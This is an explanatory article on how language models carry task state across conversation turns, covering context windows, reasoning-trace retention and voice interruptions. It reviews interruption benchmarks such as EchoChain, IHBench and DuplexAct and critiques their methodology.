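# Evaluating working memory and belief updating in language models across conversation turns

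## What does a language model carry from one turn to the next?

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The user writes or speaks, the model replies, and the user responds. Research on working memory and belief updating examines how well these models keep track of a task when the conversation changes. A researcher might interrupt a voice assistant, alter a fact halfway through a problem, spread the instructions over ten messages, or withdraw evidence the model has already used. The model should then retain the original task, take the new information into account, and change only the conclusions that depend on that information.

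Suppose a user wants help with a dinner for four, with one vegetarian guest and a budget of 80 pounds. The assistant has settled on asparagus (16 pounds), sea bass for three (36), a mushroom pie for the vegetarian (8) and a lemon tart (14), which makes 74 pounds. It is explaining how to cook the fish when the user says that the budget is now 50. Most people would know how to continue. Whether the assistant can do so depends partly on what text is available to it at that moment.

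### The conversation as a stored text

A language model's knowledge and skills lie in its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets in training and that a conversation does not change. If a user mentions a vegetarian guest, the model can use that fact in a later reply only because the software sends it the earlier messages again.

*Multi-round Conversation*, a programming guide from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives an example of a chat with two questions. The program first sends one message asking for the highest mountain in the world. When the user then asks "What is the second?", which would make no sense alone, the program sends three messages: the original question, the model's reply about Mount Everest, and the new question. DeepSeek calls this interface "stateless" because the server keeps no record of the conversation between requests. OpenAI also describes its text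 generation as stateless. It offers to store the conversation on its servers so that the programmer sends only the new message and a reference to the previous response, but the model still has to process the whole history, and OpenAI bills all of it as input.

Models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or a piece of one. A turn is a single message from the user or the model, though some developers use the word for a full exchange, from the user's request to the model's final reply. The context window is the text or audio that a model can read when it produces its next words. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the response itself in the window, along with the developer's instructions, attached documents and the results of any tools. It lists sizes of 200,000 tokens for some Claude models and a million for others.

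When a conversation outgrows the context window, the model can no longer read all of it. Some chat programs drop the oldest messages first. Anthropic also offers compaction, in which the server replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. After either step, a detail from the opening message, such as a guest who eats no meat, may be lost. Length matters even when everything fits, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

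The software uses a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing most of the conversation for every reply. Each layer of a typical model turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model produces the next token, each layer forms another list, the query, and compares it with all the keys so far. Token i receives a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the query, kᵢ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in each key. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to those weights. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so new text at the end doesn't change them and the software can store them for reuse.

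The cache adds no information to the text. If the provider deletes it and runs the same conversation through the model again, the model computes the same keys and values, apart from rounding. According to Anthropic, caching changes what customers pay for repeated tokens, but those tokens still count towards the context window. The cache also doesn't preserve traces of text that the software has removed. Anthropic's *Context editing* notes that clearing old reasoning invalidates the cache from the point of the cut. The model then has to process everything after that point again without the removed text.

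Each turn therefore adds to the record without changing what is already there. When the user lowers the budget from 80 to 50, the conversation contains both figures, and the model has to work out from their order and wording which one applies. The model must also recover the rest of the task state (the goal, the constraints, the facts given and the progress made) from the text each time, because in an ordinary chat there is no separate, corrected copy of it.

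### Reasoning that the model may not see again

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. According to OpenAI, this reasoning trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In the dinner example, the trace might mention a cheaper fish that the model considered and rejected, or include an estimate of each course's maximum cost. Those notes would be useful when the budget falls, but whether the model can consult them depends on the model's developer and the programmer who builds the assistant.

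Developers largely agree that when a model pauses its reasoning to use a tool, such as to look up the price of sea bass, it should get its reasoning trace back along with the result. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* likens the encrypted trace to a "save state" from which the model resumes, and Anthropic requires programmers to return the reasoning with the tool's output. Developers handle the trace differently once the model has finished its reply and the user writes again.

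OpenAI used to discard the reasoning trace at the end of each exchange. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which messages carry over from step to step but reasoning does not. The current guide, which covers models up to GPT-6.2, dates the change to GPT-5.6. Earlier models receive only the reasoning from the current exchange by default, while GPT-5.6 models also receive any available reasoning from previous exchanges. Programmers can choose between the two behaviours on models that support both.

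Anthropic has moved in the same direction, model by model. Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and Sonnet models from 4.6 onward keep earlier reasoning by default. Older Opus and Sonnet models lose it, as do Haiku models up to 4.5, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* includes the newer Haiku 5.5 among the models that can build on reasoning from earlier turns. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, Gemini models from 3.5 Flash onward use the reasoning from all previous turns if the programmer sends back the encrypted signatures that represent it. Programmers may clear these signatures to save tokens.

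DeepSeek is the main exception. Its guide *思考模式* ("Thinking mode") explains that the API ignores earlier reasoning in plain chat, even if the program sends it, but puts that reasoning back into the context when the request includes tools the model may use. *Thinking Mode*, an older English version of the guide, tied the rule to whether the model had called a tool, so the policy has changed even within one company. Qwen3.6, which anyone can download, has a new option to keep reasoning from past messages, according to SGLang, a project that makes software for running such models.

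A model may not receive its earlier reasoning even when the default is to keep it. Anthropic ties each block of reasoning to everything that came before it, and if a program changes an earlier message, the interface either returns an error or drops the block. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so a conversation that moves from Fable to Opus continues without it, though Fable can read it again if the conversation moves back. OpenAI removes reasoning when a conversation switches to another family of models and, from GPT-6.2 onward, when someone edits the text that preceded it.

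This complicates test design. One way to study updating is to make two copies of a conversation, change the budget in an early message of one, and compare the replies. On the newest models, that edit can remove the reasoning that followed it, so the copies differ in more than the budget. A test that stores only the visible messages and sends them back as plain text removes the reasoning from every model, including those that would keep it in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic both report in the response which reasoning they dropped, so testers can check. How much the loss matters depends on the task. The final menu shows which dishes the model chose, but seldom which ones it rejected or why, and a cheaper plan would probably use some of the rejected dishes.

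### Speech that the user did not hear

In a spoken conversation, the model may have generated more than the user heard. OpenAI notes that its server produces audio faster than a device can play it, so when the user interrupts, the device has already received some speech that it hasn't played. In the dinner example, the user interrupts during the instructions for the fish, but the assistant may already have generated the instructions for the pie and the tart.

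The system has to decide how much of the model's explanation to record. If it records everything the model generated, the model will carry on as though the user already knew how to make the tart. Recording only what the user heard keeps the model and the user in the same conversation, but the model then has to generate the rest of its explanation again.

OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes a speech interface whose server keeps the conversation as a list of items from the user and the model. After an interruption, the program on the user's device can tell the server to truncate the assistant's last message. The server then cuts its audio to match what the device played and deletes the message's text transcript, so that no unheard words stay in the context. *REST*, from the Russian provider Yandex Cloud, documents an equivalent command with a field for the cut-off point in milliseconds.

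When a user interrupts a voice assistant, the stored transcript may include words the user never heard. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported expecting the transcript to contain roughly the words the user had heard and no more, but it didn't. In *Livekit interrupt logic*, another developer compared the audio Gemini had sent with a recording of the call and found that the model's sentence continued well past the word where the sound cut off. These are individual complaints and don't show how often such mismatches occur. They do give a tester reason to check the stored record before blaming the model for skipping a step, because the model may have generated that step in audio the user never heard.

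### Remember, integrate, revise

In a written chat, the model can read the full record of the dinner, including the four guests, the vegetarian, the old budget and the new one. If its reply is wrong, the fault lies in what it did with the text. The model has to preserve and revise the task state, an ability that *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls state-update reasoning. *EchoChain* is a set of tests in which a simulated user interrupts voice assistants.

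Modi and colleagues list three requirements in their instructions for the model that plans the test conversations. When a user interrupts, an assistant should remember what it was explaining, integrate the new evidence with its partly finished reasoning, and revise its conclusions without losing the earlier context. In a companion prompt for the model that plays the user, they suggest interruptions such as a budget that drops to 60 or 70 percent of the original, or a dietary need the user forgot to mention. The fall from 80 pounds to 50 is about that size. They also rule out interruptions that only repeat what the user has already said, which would test nothing because they contain no new evidence.

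A correct continuation of the dinner conversation might replace the asparagus with tomato soup at 8 pounds and the sea bass with roast chicken at 20 pounds, and keep the mushroom pie and the lemon tart, for a total of exactly 50 pounds. It would then explain how to cook the chicken, because the user was in the middle of a cooking lesson.

An assistant can get this wrong in several ways. It might say that 50 pounds is no problem but go back to the sea bass, as if the old budget still applied. It might propose a sensible menu for 45 pounds but include roast chicken for all four people, which leaves the vegetarian without a main course. Or it might correctly work out that 50 pounds is 12.50 a head, enough for a good meal at home, but not plan the dinner.

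The sea bass reply is a failure to integrate, and the remark about 12.50 a head is a failure to remember what the assistant was doing. The missing vegetarian is harder to classify, because the reply alone does not show whether the assistant lost track of the guest or rebuilt the menu carelessly while the guest's needs were still plain in the text. A tester also has to decide in advance what counts as losing context. For example, an entirely new menu for 50 pounds could satisfy every constraint but discard a pie and a tart that still fitted the budget.

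In psychology, working memory is the limited store that holds and updates information while a person is using it. For a language model, the term has a narrower meaning here. It refers to the ability measured by tests modelled on the psychological ones, such as keeping track of the latest of several values. The size of the context window, which Anthropic likens to a "working memory", shows only how much a model can read. A model with room for a million tokens can still pick the wrong budget when a conversation mentions two.

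A model's belief is the answer or probability it gives when asked whether something is true. The term does not imply inner experience. If asked whether the sea bass menu fits the budget, the assistant should say yes before the interruption and no after it. Belief updating is any such change in response to new information, whether or not the information justifies it. An assistant that concludes from the new budget that the fourth guest eats chicken has also updated a belief.

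## What goes wrong when a user cuts in with new information?

The user in the dinner example interrupts the cooking lesson to mention the new budget. People often talk over each other and over voice assistants. How an assistant handles an interruption depends partly on whether it can process speech while producing its own.

### Listening while speaking

A half-duplex system handles one speaker at a time. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the successor, Advanced Voice Mode, as a single model that still worked in turns. It waited for silence before responding, so it could start talking when the user had only paused to think. A full-duplex system keeps processing the user's speech while it talks. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is full-duplex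 and decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause or interrupt.

Some commercial assistants fall between the two. They keep the microphone open while they talk but don't revise a sentence in progress. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, when the system detects an interruption, it cancels the reply it is generating, and the history keeps only what was already sent to the user's device. AWS describes much the same behaviour for Amazon's Nova Sonic, which stops generating speech and switches to listening. The model then generates a new reply from a history that ends with its unfinished sentence and the user's interruption.

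Modi and colleagues class all four assistants they tested on EchoChain as full-duplex, including a Gemini and a Nova model. The documentation covers other versions of these two models. If the tested versions worked the same way as the documented ones, they had to resume and change a half-finished explanation rather than revise a sentence while speaking it.

### How EchoChain stages an interruption

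Labelbox, a company that supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, published the EchoChain paper in April 2026. Each conversation starts from a topic such as interview practice, weekly meal planning or a technical support call. A planning model outlines the conversation. From the second message onwards, the simulated user writes both an ordinary request and an interruption of one or two sentences.

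The simulated user writes the interruption before the assistant has answered, so it has to suit any sensible answer. Software then turns both texts into speech, using the same cloned human voice throughout a conversation. In Labelbox's blind comparisons, raters preferred cloned and human recordings about equally often. Because the audio is ready in advance, the test program can play every assistant the same interruption at the same delay after the assistant starts to speak.

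However, assistants aren't all at the same point in their explanations when the user cuts in after the delay. In a conversation about how to deliver a sales tagline, Grok had only introduced the line when the user cut in, while GPT-realtime had already begun to explain where to pause.

Grading starts with a language model, which reads the transcripts and flags likely failures. Human graders then listen to the conversations and reject any that are incoherent, contrived or badly recorded. For each conversation they keep, a grader writes a list of criteria specific to it and marks all four assistants' replies without knowing which assistant produced which. An expert reviewer checks the marks. An assistant passes a conversation only if it meets every criterion.

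### Inertia, amnesia and displacement

*Introducing EchoChain* (Modi, 2026) defines contextual inertia as reasoning that continues as if no new information had arrived, as when the dinner assistant returned to the sea bass. In objective displacement, the assistant treats the interruption as a separate request and abandons the original task, as in the reply that stopped at 12.50 a head. Two other benchmarks, IHBench and DuplexAct, more directly address returning to the original task after an interruption.

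Interruption amnesia is less clearly defined, because Modi and colleagues give two definitions. Under one, the assistant uses the update and then forgets it later in the same reply. It might swap the sea bass for roast chicken to bring the menu down to 50 pounds, then recommend a bottle of wine because there are 30 pounds left over. Under the other, it remembers the update but forgets something older, such as the fact that one guest is vegetarian. A developer would probably look for different causes in the two cases, but EchoChain counts them together.

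In the published example of amnesia, a user asked for a script for a work call about three projects, with every deadline in both Pacific and Eastern time. The user later interrupted to change the order of the projects and move one deadline. Gemini and GPT-realtime both made the changes, but each lost the older instruction and gave one deadline in Pacific time only. Gemini's transcript also gives 10 am Pacific as 1 am Eastern, and the grader passed it on a criterion that required 1 pm. Either the grader missed the error or the transcript doesn't match what Gemini said.

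In the example of contextual inertia, an assistant had suggested either barbecue crisps with ginger beer or beef jerky with iced black tea. The user asked for a choice between them, then interrupted to rule out caffeine. Grok had already chosen the crisps and ginger beer, which contain none. It correctly said that ginger beer is caffeine-free and black tea isn't, but then switched to the tea. Nova also dropped the crisps, choosing jerky with sparkling water, although the user had asked for something crunchy.

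Both assistants gave up an answer that still held, so neither was stuck on its old one. Only GPT-realtime had chosen the tea and needed to change its answer, which it did. The category evidently covers misusing an update as well as ignoring it, and its name suggests a cause that these two replies don't show. The example also shows a drawback of writing interruptions in advance, since the same sentence meant that GPT-realtime had to revise its choice while the other three only had to confirm theirs.

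The tagline conversation is a clearer example of objective displacement. The user wanted to know where to pause and which word to stress, and interrupted to ask for a follow-up sentence as well. Gemini wrote the sentence and offered to practise the rhythm, but gave no advice on either the pause or the stress. It failed four of the five criteria.

### Results on 200 conversations

All four assistants faced the same 200 conversations. The table gives the share that each passed and the number of failures of each kind.

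| Assistant | Passed | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 | 0 |

Grok leads GPT-realtime by seven conversations, which is too few to say which is better. Nova and Gemini are clearly behind. A failed conversation may still be useful, though, since even Gemini met 64.8 percent of the individual criteria.

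The assistants fail in different ways. Half of Nova's failures are contextual inertia, so its main problem is applying the update. More than three quarters of Gemini's are amnesia or displacement, so it usually deals with the interruption but loses something else. GPT-realtime's failures are more evenly spread. Modi and colleagues say Grok retains the original task well because it had only 16 cases of displacement, but Nova also had 16, out of more failures. Amnesia is the most common failure overall, with 202 of 527 cases against 182 for inertia, but it might well not be if the graders had counted its two forms separately.

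These percentages don't estimate how often an assistant fails when an ordinary user interrupts it. Labelbox's pipeline sends candidate failures to the human graders, so conversations that gave an assistant trouble were more likely to enter the set. The automatic screener's prompt includes instructions to be strict and to prefer a false alarm to a missed failure, but also to report a failure only when the assistant shows no memory or no integration at all, so it is hard to know how inclusive the screening was. Real users also make easy interruptions, which a screener looking for failures would tend to leave out. The ranking could also be distorted if the flagged failures came mostly from one of the four assistants, because the set would then contain more of the cases that assistant handles badly.

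### Did the interruption cause the failures?

Labelbox ran a control to test whether the assistants failed because of the interruption or because the conversations were hard. In the control, the assistant finished its answer before the user supplied the same new information as an ordinary message. Across 48 conversations and four assistants, failures fell 40.2 percent, from 92 with the interruption to 55 without it. Modi and colleagues conclude that EchoChain measures a real difficulty with full-duplex conversation, not just hard tasks.

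Even if the control's result is taken at face value, the interruption doesn't explain three in five of the failures. The result is also doubtful because of how Labelbox seems to have chosen the conversations. Modi writes that the team "took conversations that failed at the moment of interruption and replayed them" without the interruption.

The problem with this is regression to the mean. When results depend partly on luck, cases picked for bad results tend to do better the next time, even if nothing else changes. Voice models generate speech partly at random, so the same model can pass a conversation once and fail it the next time. Suppose an assistant has an even chance of failing each of 100 conversations, and interruptions make no difference. It will fail about 50. If a tester replays only those 50 without the interruption, about 25 will pass, and the interruption will seem to have caused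 half of the failures. If the tester also replayed the 50 that passed, about 25 would fail, cancelling out the apparent gain.

More generally, let p be the chance that an assistant fails a given conversation, and suppose it is the same with or without an interruption. Among the failures that the tester selects, the expected share that pass on replay is 1 − E[p²]/E[p], where E is the average over conversations. If p is 0.6 for every conversation, the share is 40 percent, about what Labelbox found. If assistants always pass some conversations and always fail the rest, the share is zero. The true figure for these models is probably in between, but it can't be determined from the control. Labelbox could have found out by rerunning the interrupted versions unchanged and counting how many failures became passes.

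The size of this bias depends on which runs Labelbox replayed. Four assistants on 48 conversations make 192 runs, and 100 of those passed with the interruption. If Labelbox replayed all 192, some of those passes could have become failures, and the bias would be smaller. But the paper describes the 40.2 percent both as the fall in total failures and as the share of failures that became passes. The two figures can match only if none of the 100 passing runs failed on replay, or if Labelbox didn't replay them. Given how erratic these assistants are, it seems more likely that Labelbox didn't replay them.

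The control also changes more than the timing, because an uninterrupted assistant has already given its whole explanation when the new information arrives. In the tagline conversation, it would have covered the pauses and the stress, so a reply containing only the follow-up sentence would still leave the user with everything they asked for. Objective displacement is much harder to commit once the assistant has completed the original objective. Interruptions probably make these conversations harder, but the 40.2 percent doesn't measure how much harder.

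### Did the assistant hear the update?

If an assistant misses the first words of an interruption, it may keep using the old budget even though it made no reasoning error. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that some full-duplex models miss these words.

The researchers studied models whose inner workings anyone can inspect, starting with Nvidia's PersonaPlex. Such a model runs in timesteps of just under a tenth of a second. At each step, it takes in a piece of the user's audio and produces a piece of its own, even if that piece is silence. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the numbers in the model's intermediate layers into predictions about words. While the user was speaking, the middle layers tended to predict the user's next word. For example, after hearing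 "their" in a question about the pros and cons of renewable energy, they favoured "own" and "pro". While the model was speaking, the predictions followed its own words.

To measure whether a model was attending to the user at a particular moment, Chang and colleagues used the probability that an intermediate layer assigned to the next piece of the user's audio, which they call perception affinity. When the user spoke to a silent model, this score rose almost at once. When the user cut into the model's speech, it took seven or eight timesteps, or about 0.6 seconds, to recover. They call this delay state inertia. It differs from EchoChain's contextual inertia, which describes a model's reply rather than its internal state.

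To test whether the delay does any harm, the researchers wrote 100 short questions that put the crucial word first, such as "Banana is a yellow fruit, right?" They paired each of 50 subjects with one true description and one false one. They played every question to the models twice, once when the model was silent and once as an interruption to a long answer. Because the researchers didn't select the questions based on results, regression to the mean can't explain a difference between the two conditions.

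PersonaPlex answered 49 percent of the questions correctly from silence and 28 percent when interrupted. The share of its replies that named the subject, which the researchers took as a sign that it had heard the first word, fell from 74 to 40 percent. Moshi, the model on which PersonaPlex is based, fell from 43 to 22 percent on correct answers and from 67 to 29 percent on naming the subject. Raon-SpeechChat did badly in both conditions, answering 10 percent correctly from silence and 3 percent when interrupted.

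The scoring probably exaggerates the harm. The judge model had to mark an answer wrong if it kept referring to the earlier topic, which only an interrupted model could do. The test for the first word also counted a plain "yes" as a miss, even if the model had heard correctly. Still, the internal measurements are consistent with the scores. After an interruption, the models attended less to the opening of the question, which contained the subject.

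Chang and colleagues also tried activation steering, a remedy that needs no training. They averaged the model's internal state over moments when it was mainly listening and subtracted the average over moments when it was mainly speaking. The difference, μ, points from speaking towards listening. When a detector picked up the user's voice, they changed the internal state h at one layer to h + αμ, where α sets the strength, and faded out the added term over three timesteps. PersonaPlex's correct answers rose from 28 to 45 percent, and the rate at which it named the subject rose from 40 to 72 percent. Moshi recovered to 34 and 64 percent on the same measures.

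The researchers built μ from separate conversations, but for PersonaPlex they tried many settings for the layer, strength and duration on the benchmark itself and reported the scores from the best ones. The gains would probably be smaller on new questions.

State inertia could account for some of EchoChain's failures, but probably not many. At an ordinary speaking pace, 0.6 seconds covers one or two words. If a user says "Fifty pounds is all I have now", the model may miss the number, but if the user says "Oh wait, my budget is fifty pounds", it misses only the "Oh wait". EchoChain instructs its simulated user to speak the second way, and the interruptions in all three published examples begin with a phrase like that. When Chang and colleagues tried their remedy on Full-Duplex-Bench, an older test whose interruptions often begin with filler, the scores barely changed. They suggest that the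 models had already begun listening by the time the important words arrived.

The published replies also suggest that mishearing doesn't explain most of the failures. In the three examples, all 12 final replies respond to the update, including the ones that failed. Grok clearly heard that caffeine was ruled out, but it still recommended black tea. By definition, interruption amnesia and objective displacement also require the assistant to have taken in at least part of what the user said. Mishearing could therefore mainly be a cause of contextual inertia, which accounts for about a third of the failures, and the caffeine example shows that some of those have another cause. A tester could settle this by asking the assistant, after each failure, what the user had just said.

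It is also unclear whether the four commercial assistants have state inertia, since Chang and colleagues tested none of them on EchoChain. A system that cancels its speech and then composes a new reply might not have this delay, or it might lose the first words for another reason, such as a slow voice detector.

### Newer voice models

Modi and colleagues' finding that no assistant passed half of the conversations applies to an older generation of models. The GPT-realtime version they tested dates from August 2025, and Google now recommends Gemini 3.8 Live. Their leaderboard, last updated on 10 March 2026, lists no newer models.

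OpenAI compared GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode on scientific questions, web search, telephone support tasks and human ratings of the conversation, but did not report an EchoChain score. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers have had access to the model since 10 September, so outside testers could now run EchoChain on it.

The newer models do very well on some other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives GPT-Live-1 97.3 percent and Grok Voice 3.0 97.0 percent on Full-Duplex-Bench, which it uses to measure conversational dynamics. Those scores can't replace an EchoChain result, because an assistant could stop when the user mentions the 50 pounds, resume without an awkward pause, and still go on explaining how to cook the sea bass.

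## Can an assistant resume where it left off?

If the user interrupts the fish lesson to ask how hot the oven should be, the assistant should answer and then return to the lesson. Earlier tests of voice assistants covered answering the interruption much better than returning to the original task.

In the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench, testers play recorded speech to a model and, after an interruption, check whether the model takes its turn and how quickly, according to *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026). GPT-4o also rates the reply for coherence and relevance. Version 1.5 has 498 recordings, according to *DiffuPlex* (2026), and adds background speech, remarks to a third person and backchannels, the "mm-hm" sounds people make to show they are following. It also records whether an assistant resumes. The model in *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) did so 72 percent of the time after the user spoke to someone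 else. But such remarks don't change the task, so the assistant only has to keep going. Version 2 uses whole conversations, with interruptions at pauses and a focus on corrections, and version 3 tests tool use when users stumble over their words. In *IHBench*, Tang, Salimi and colleagues (2026) argue that none of these tests measures whether an assistant returns to the right step of a procedure.

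### Six interruptions and six recoveries

Boson AI, a company that develops voice models, published IHBench in June 2026. The benchmark's conversations are customer-service calls in which the assistant must complete a series of stages in order. In one, to arrange a home inspection for a disaster victim, the assistant must verify the caller's identity, confirm the address, ask about hazards, collect convenient times, get consent and book the visit. The assistant therefore has a definite place to return to, which a free-flowing chat often lacks.

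Language models write the calls. One model plans each exchange and decides whether the user will interrupt, and others write what the assistant and the user say. The model that plays the user is given the assistant's whole line and marks the word where it interrupts. It may react only to the words before that point. Another model then checks whether the user responds to anything it could not have heard. The researchers generated 50 calls and kept 45, which contain 428 interruptions of six types.

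| Interruption | Number | Example | Correct recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 105 | The user won't give personal details by phone | Address the concern without arguing and offer alternatives |
| Impatient | 84 | The user wants to skip the explanation | Skip it and move to the next step |
| Normal | 81 | The user adds a deadline | Take in the detail, then continue the procedure |
| Topic switch | 73 | The user asks about unpaid invoices | Answer briefly, then return to the procedure |
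| Filler | 60 | The user says "mm-hm" | Finish the interrupted sentence without repeating anything |
| Correction | 25 | The user changes an email address given earlier | Accept the new address and continue |

When the user interrupts with filler, the assistant must resume exactly where it left off. After any other interruption, it should keep its place in the procedure but start a new sentence. For example, when the disaster victim asks why she has to verify her case again, an assistant fails if it just completes the sentence she interrupted.

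In one of the published examples, the assistant is reading back an email address when the user says that it shouldn't contain a hyphen. A good response accepts the correction and then says that the assistant is sending the summary, which was the next step. A bad response only accepts the correction. It contains no false statement, but the user has to ask for the summary again. EchoChain calls this failure objective displacement.

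IHBench gives each model two scores. For task fulfilment, a judge model compares the response with one that GPT-4o Audio, an older OpenAI model, gave at the same point, and picks the one that better achieves what the assistant should do next. A win rate of 50 percent means the model is level with GPT-4o Audio. The judge must always pick a winner, even when both responses are poor, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee good responses. For recovery quality, the judge checks each response against two to four criteria written for that interruption, such as whether the assistant repeated itself. The response passes only if it meets all of them.

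### What a "mm-hm" does to the scores

Tang and colleagues tested 27 configurations of models, some of them the same model with and without reasoning. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Task fulfilment (win rate) | Recovery quality | Recovery after filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2, medium reasoning | 72.8% | 62.4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with thinking | 63.2% | 60.5% | 14% |
| GPT Realtime | 59.7% | 68.0% | 31% |
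| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 58.6% | 70.4% | 68% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 50% by definition | 65.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 30.4% | 67.6% | 46% |

GPT Realtime 2 had the highest win rate on task fulfilment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking ranked first on recovery quality. Qwen3-Omni, which anyone can download, handled the interruptions about as well as GPT Realtime but seldom matched GPT-4o Audio on the next part of the task.

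Models differed most in how they handled filler. After the user said "mm-hm", GPT models finished their sentence correctly 7 to 31 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 models 62 to 68 percent, and the newer Gemini 3.x models only 13 to 32 percent. Some GPT models started the sentence again, some thanked the user for following along, and some said something else.

These failures account for most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over GPT Realtime 2. Filler makes up 14 percent of the interruptions, so the 49-point gap between the two models on filler accounts for about 7 points of their 8-point overall difference. On the other five types, the published rates work out to about 71 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69 percent for GPT Realtime 2. GPT-4o Audio, the oldest of OpenAI's models in the test, would come first at about 75 percent, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order.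 It would therefore help a developer choosing between these models to know how often "mm-hm" will actually stop the assistant.

Models handled new details and changes of topic fairly well but had more trouble with impatience. The closed models, which only their developers can run, met all the criteria in 48 to 69 percent of the impatience cases. IHBench provides the least evidence on corrections, which are the closest match to a revised budget. It has only 25 of them, so the margin of error for a single model is usually 13 to 20 points.

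### Long calls and clear speech

As the calls went on, most models did worse on task fulfilment. Tang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model to estimate how the odds of a win changed with each further user message. The odds fell for 24 of the 26 configurations they compared with GPT-4o Audio. The two exceptions were GPT Realtime 1.5 and one configuration of GPT Realtime 2.

The average slope was −0.016 per message for closed models and −0.053 for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model that started out winning half the time against GPT-4o Audio would win about 44 percent of the time fifteen messages later at the closed models' average slope, and 31 percent at the open-weight models'.

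The drop in win rate doesn't quite show that the models forget their place in a long call, because it could also happen if GPT-4o Audio, the opponent, does relatively well late in a conversation. The recovery-quality scores don't depend on an opponent, so analyzing them the same way would be more informative.

To test whether the models had trouble processing speech, the researchers also reran 15 configurations with transcripts instead of recordings. They left out OpenAI's models because those don't accept text alone. Scores for the six Gemini configurations differed by less than one percentage point between speech and text on both measures. The nine open-weight configurations did better with text, by about 8 points on task fulfilment and 6 on recovery quality.

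A model that restarts its sentence after reading a perfect transcript of "mm-hm" has misjudged what to say, so mishearing doesn't explain Gemini's failures. Mishearing explains some of the open-weight models' failures, but Gemini's lead over them in task fulfilment is generally larger than the 8 points they gain when given text instead of audio.

This result applies only to clear speech. The models received each interruption as a complete recording that speech-recognition software had already checked. In real time, a model may miss the first words of an interruption because it is still talking, as Chang and colleagues found with PersonaPlex. IHBench can't detect that problem because nobody interrupts the tested model while it speaks. The model receives a record of a call in which another model spoke the assistant's lines, then writes the next line.

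### Coming back at the right moment

In *DuplexAct*, testers interrupt the model in real time. Dong, Tan and colleagues published its 4,691 test cases in October 2026, just over half of them from recordings of real conversations. They score each case in two stages. The first, immediate execution, measures whether the model did the right kind of thing at the right moment, such as stopping, waiting or speaking again. The second, follow-through, measures whether what the model did next suited the situation.

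The most relevant action here is Recover. The test program gets the model talking, and GPT-5.4 follows the transcript and chooses when to play a prerecorded interruption. This improves on EchoChain's fixed delay because the interruption is more likely to fit what the model has just said. The model passes the first stage if it starts a reply of more than three words between two seconds before the interruption ends and five seconds after. GPT-5.4 then judges whether the reply makes the adjustment the interruption required.

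Dong and colleagues calculate follow-through only for cases that passed the first stage, so a model's overall success rate is its first-stage pass rate multiplied by its follow-through rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, for example, came back in time in 97.0 percent of cases and responded suitably in 78.6 percent of those, so it succeeded in about 76 percent of all cases.

| Assistant | Came back in time | Responded suitably, if in time | Both |
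|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 91.3% | 84.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 97.0% | 78.6% | 76% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 77.7% | 90.3% | 70% |
| Grok Voice | 80.5% | 84.0% | 68% |

Gemini scored highest on timing and GPT-Realtime-2.1 on follow-through. Overall, Qwen and Gemini were too close to rank, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 fell behind them because it often didn't reply in time. The best open-weight model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, scored only about 30 percent.

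These rates are high compared with the EchoChain results, but a model can succeed at Recover without resuming anything. In one of the six kinds of interruption, the user changes the subject. If the user asks "Where are you from?" during a chat about the weather, the correct response is to drop the weather. In IHBench, an assistant that dropped the procedure after a topic switch would fail. Both rules are reasonable in their own settings, but a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on the other. The Recover judge also considers only whether the reply suits the interruption, so an assistant that gave the right oven temperature and never mentioned the fish again could pass.

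The closed models had the most trouble when the user had missed something and needed to hear it again. Follow-through in these cases was 60 percent for Grok, 62 for Qwen, 67 for Gemini and 83 for GPT-Realtime-2.1. Grok and Qwen both scored above 95 percent when the user changed the subject. A model can answer a new question with little more than the question itself, but to repeat the right part of an answer, it has to identify which part the user didn't catch.

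### Changing an answer without stopping

Sometimes an assistant should keep talking when the user speaks, which DuplexAct calls Hold Floor. If the user says "uh-huh", the assistant should carry on as before. A quick "Yeah. Yeah." can mean that the user has understood and would like a shorter explanation, and a doubtful "Hmm?" can mean that the explanation needs to be simpler.

The ten models in this part of the test usually kept talking. On average, they did so in 90.5 percent of cases that called for carrying on, 85.4 percent of those that called for a shorter answer and 88.9 percent of those that called for a simpler one. Follow-through was 73.3 percent for carrying on, but 4.5 percent for shortening and 5.7 percent for simplifying. GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking in 99 of the cases that called for a shorter answer, but shortened none of those answers to the judge's satisfaction.

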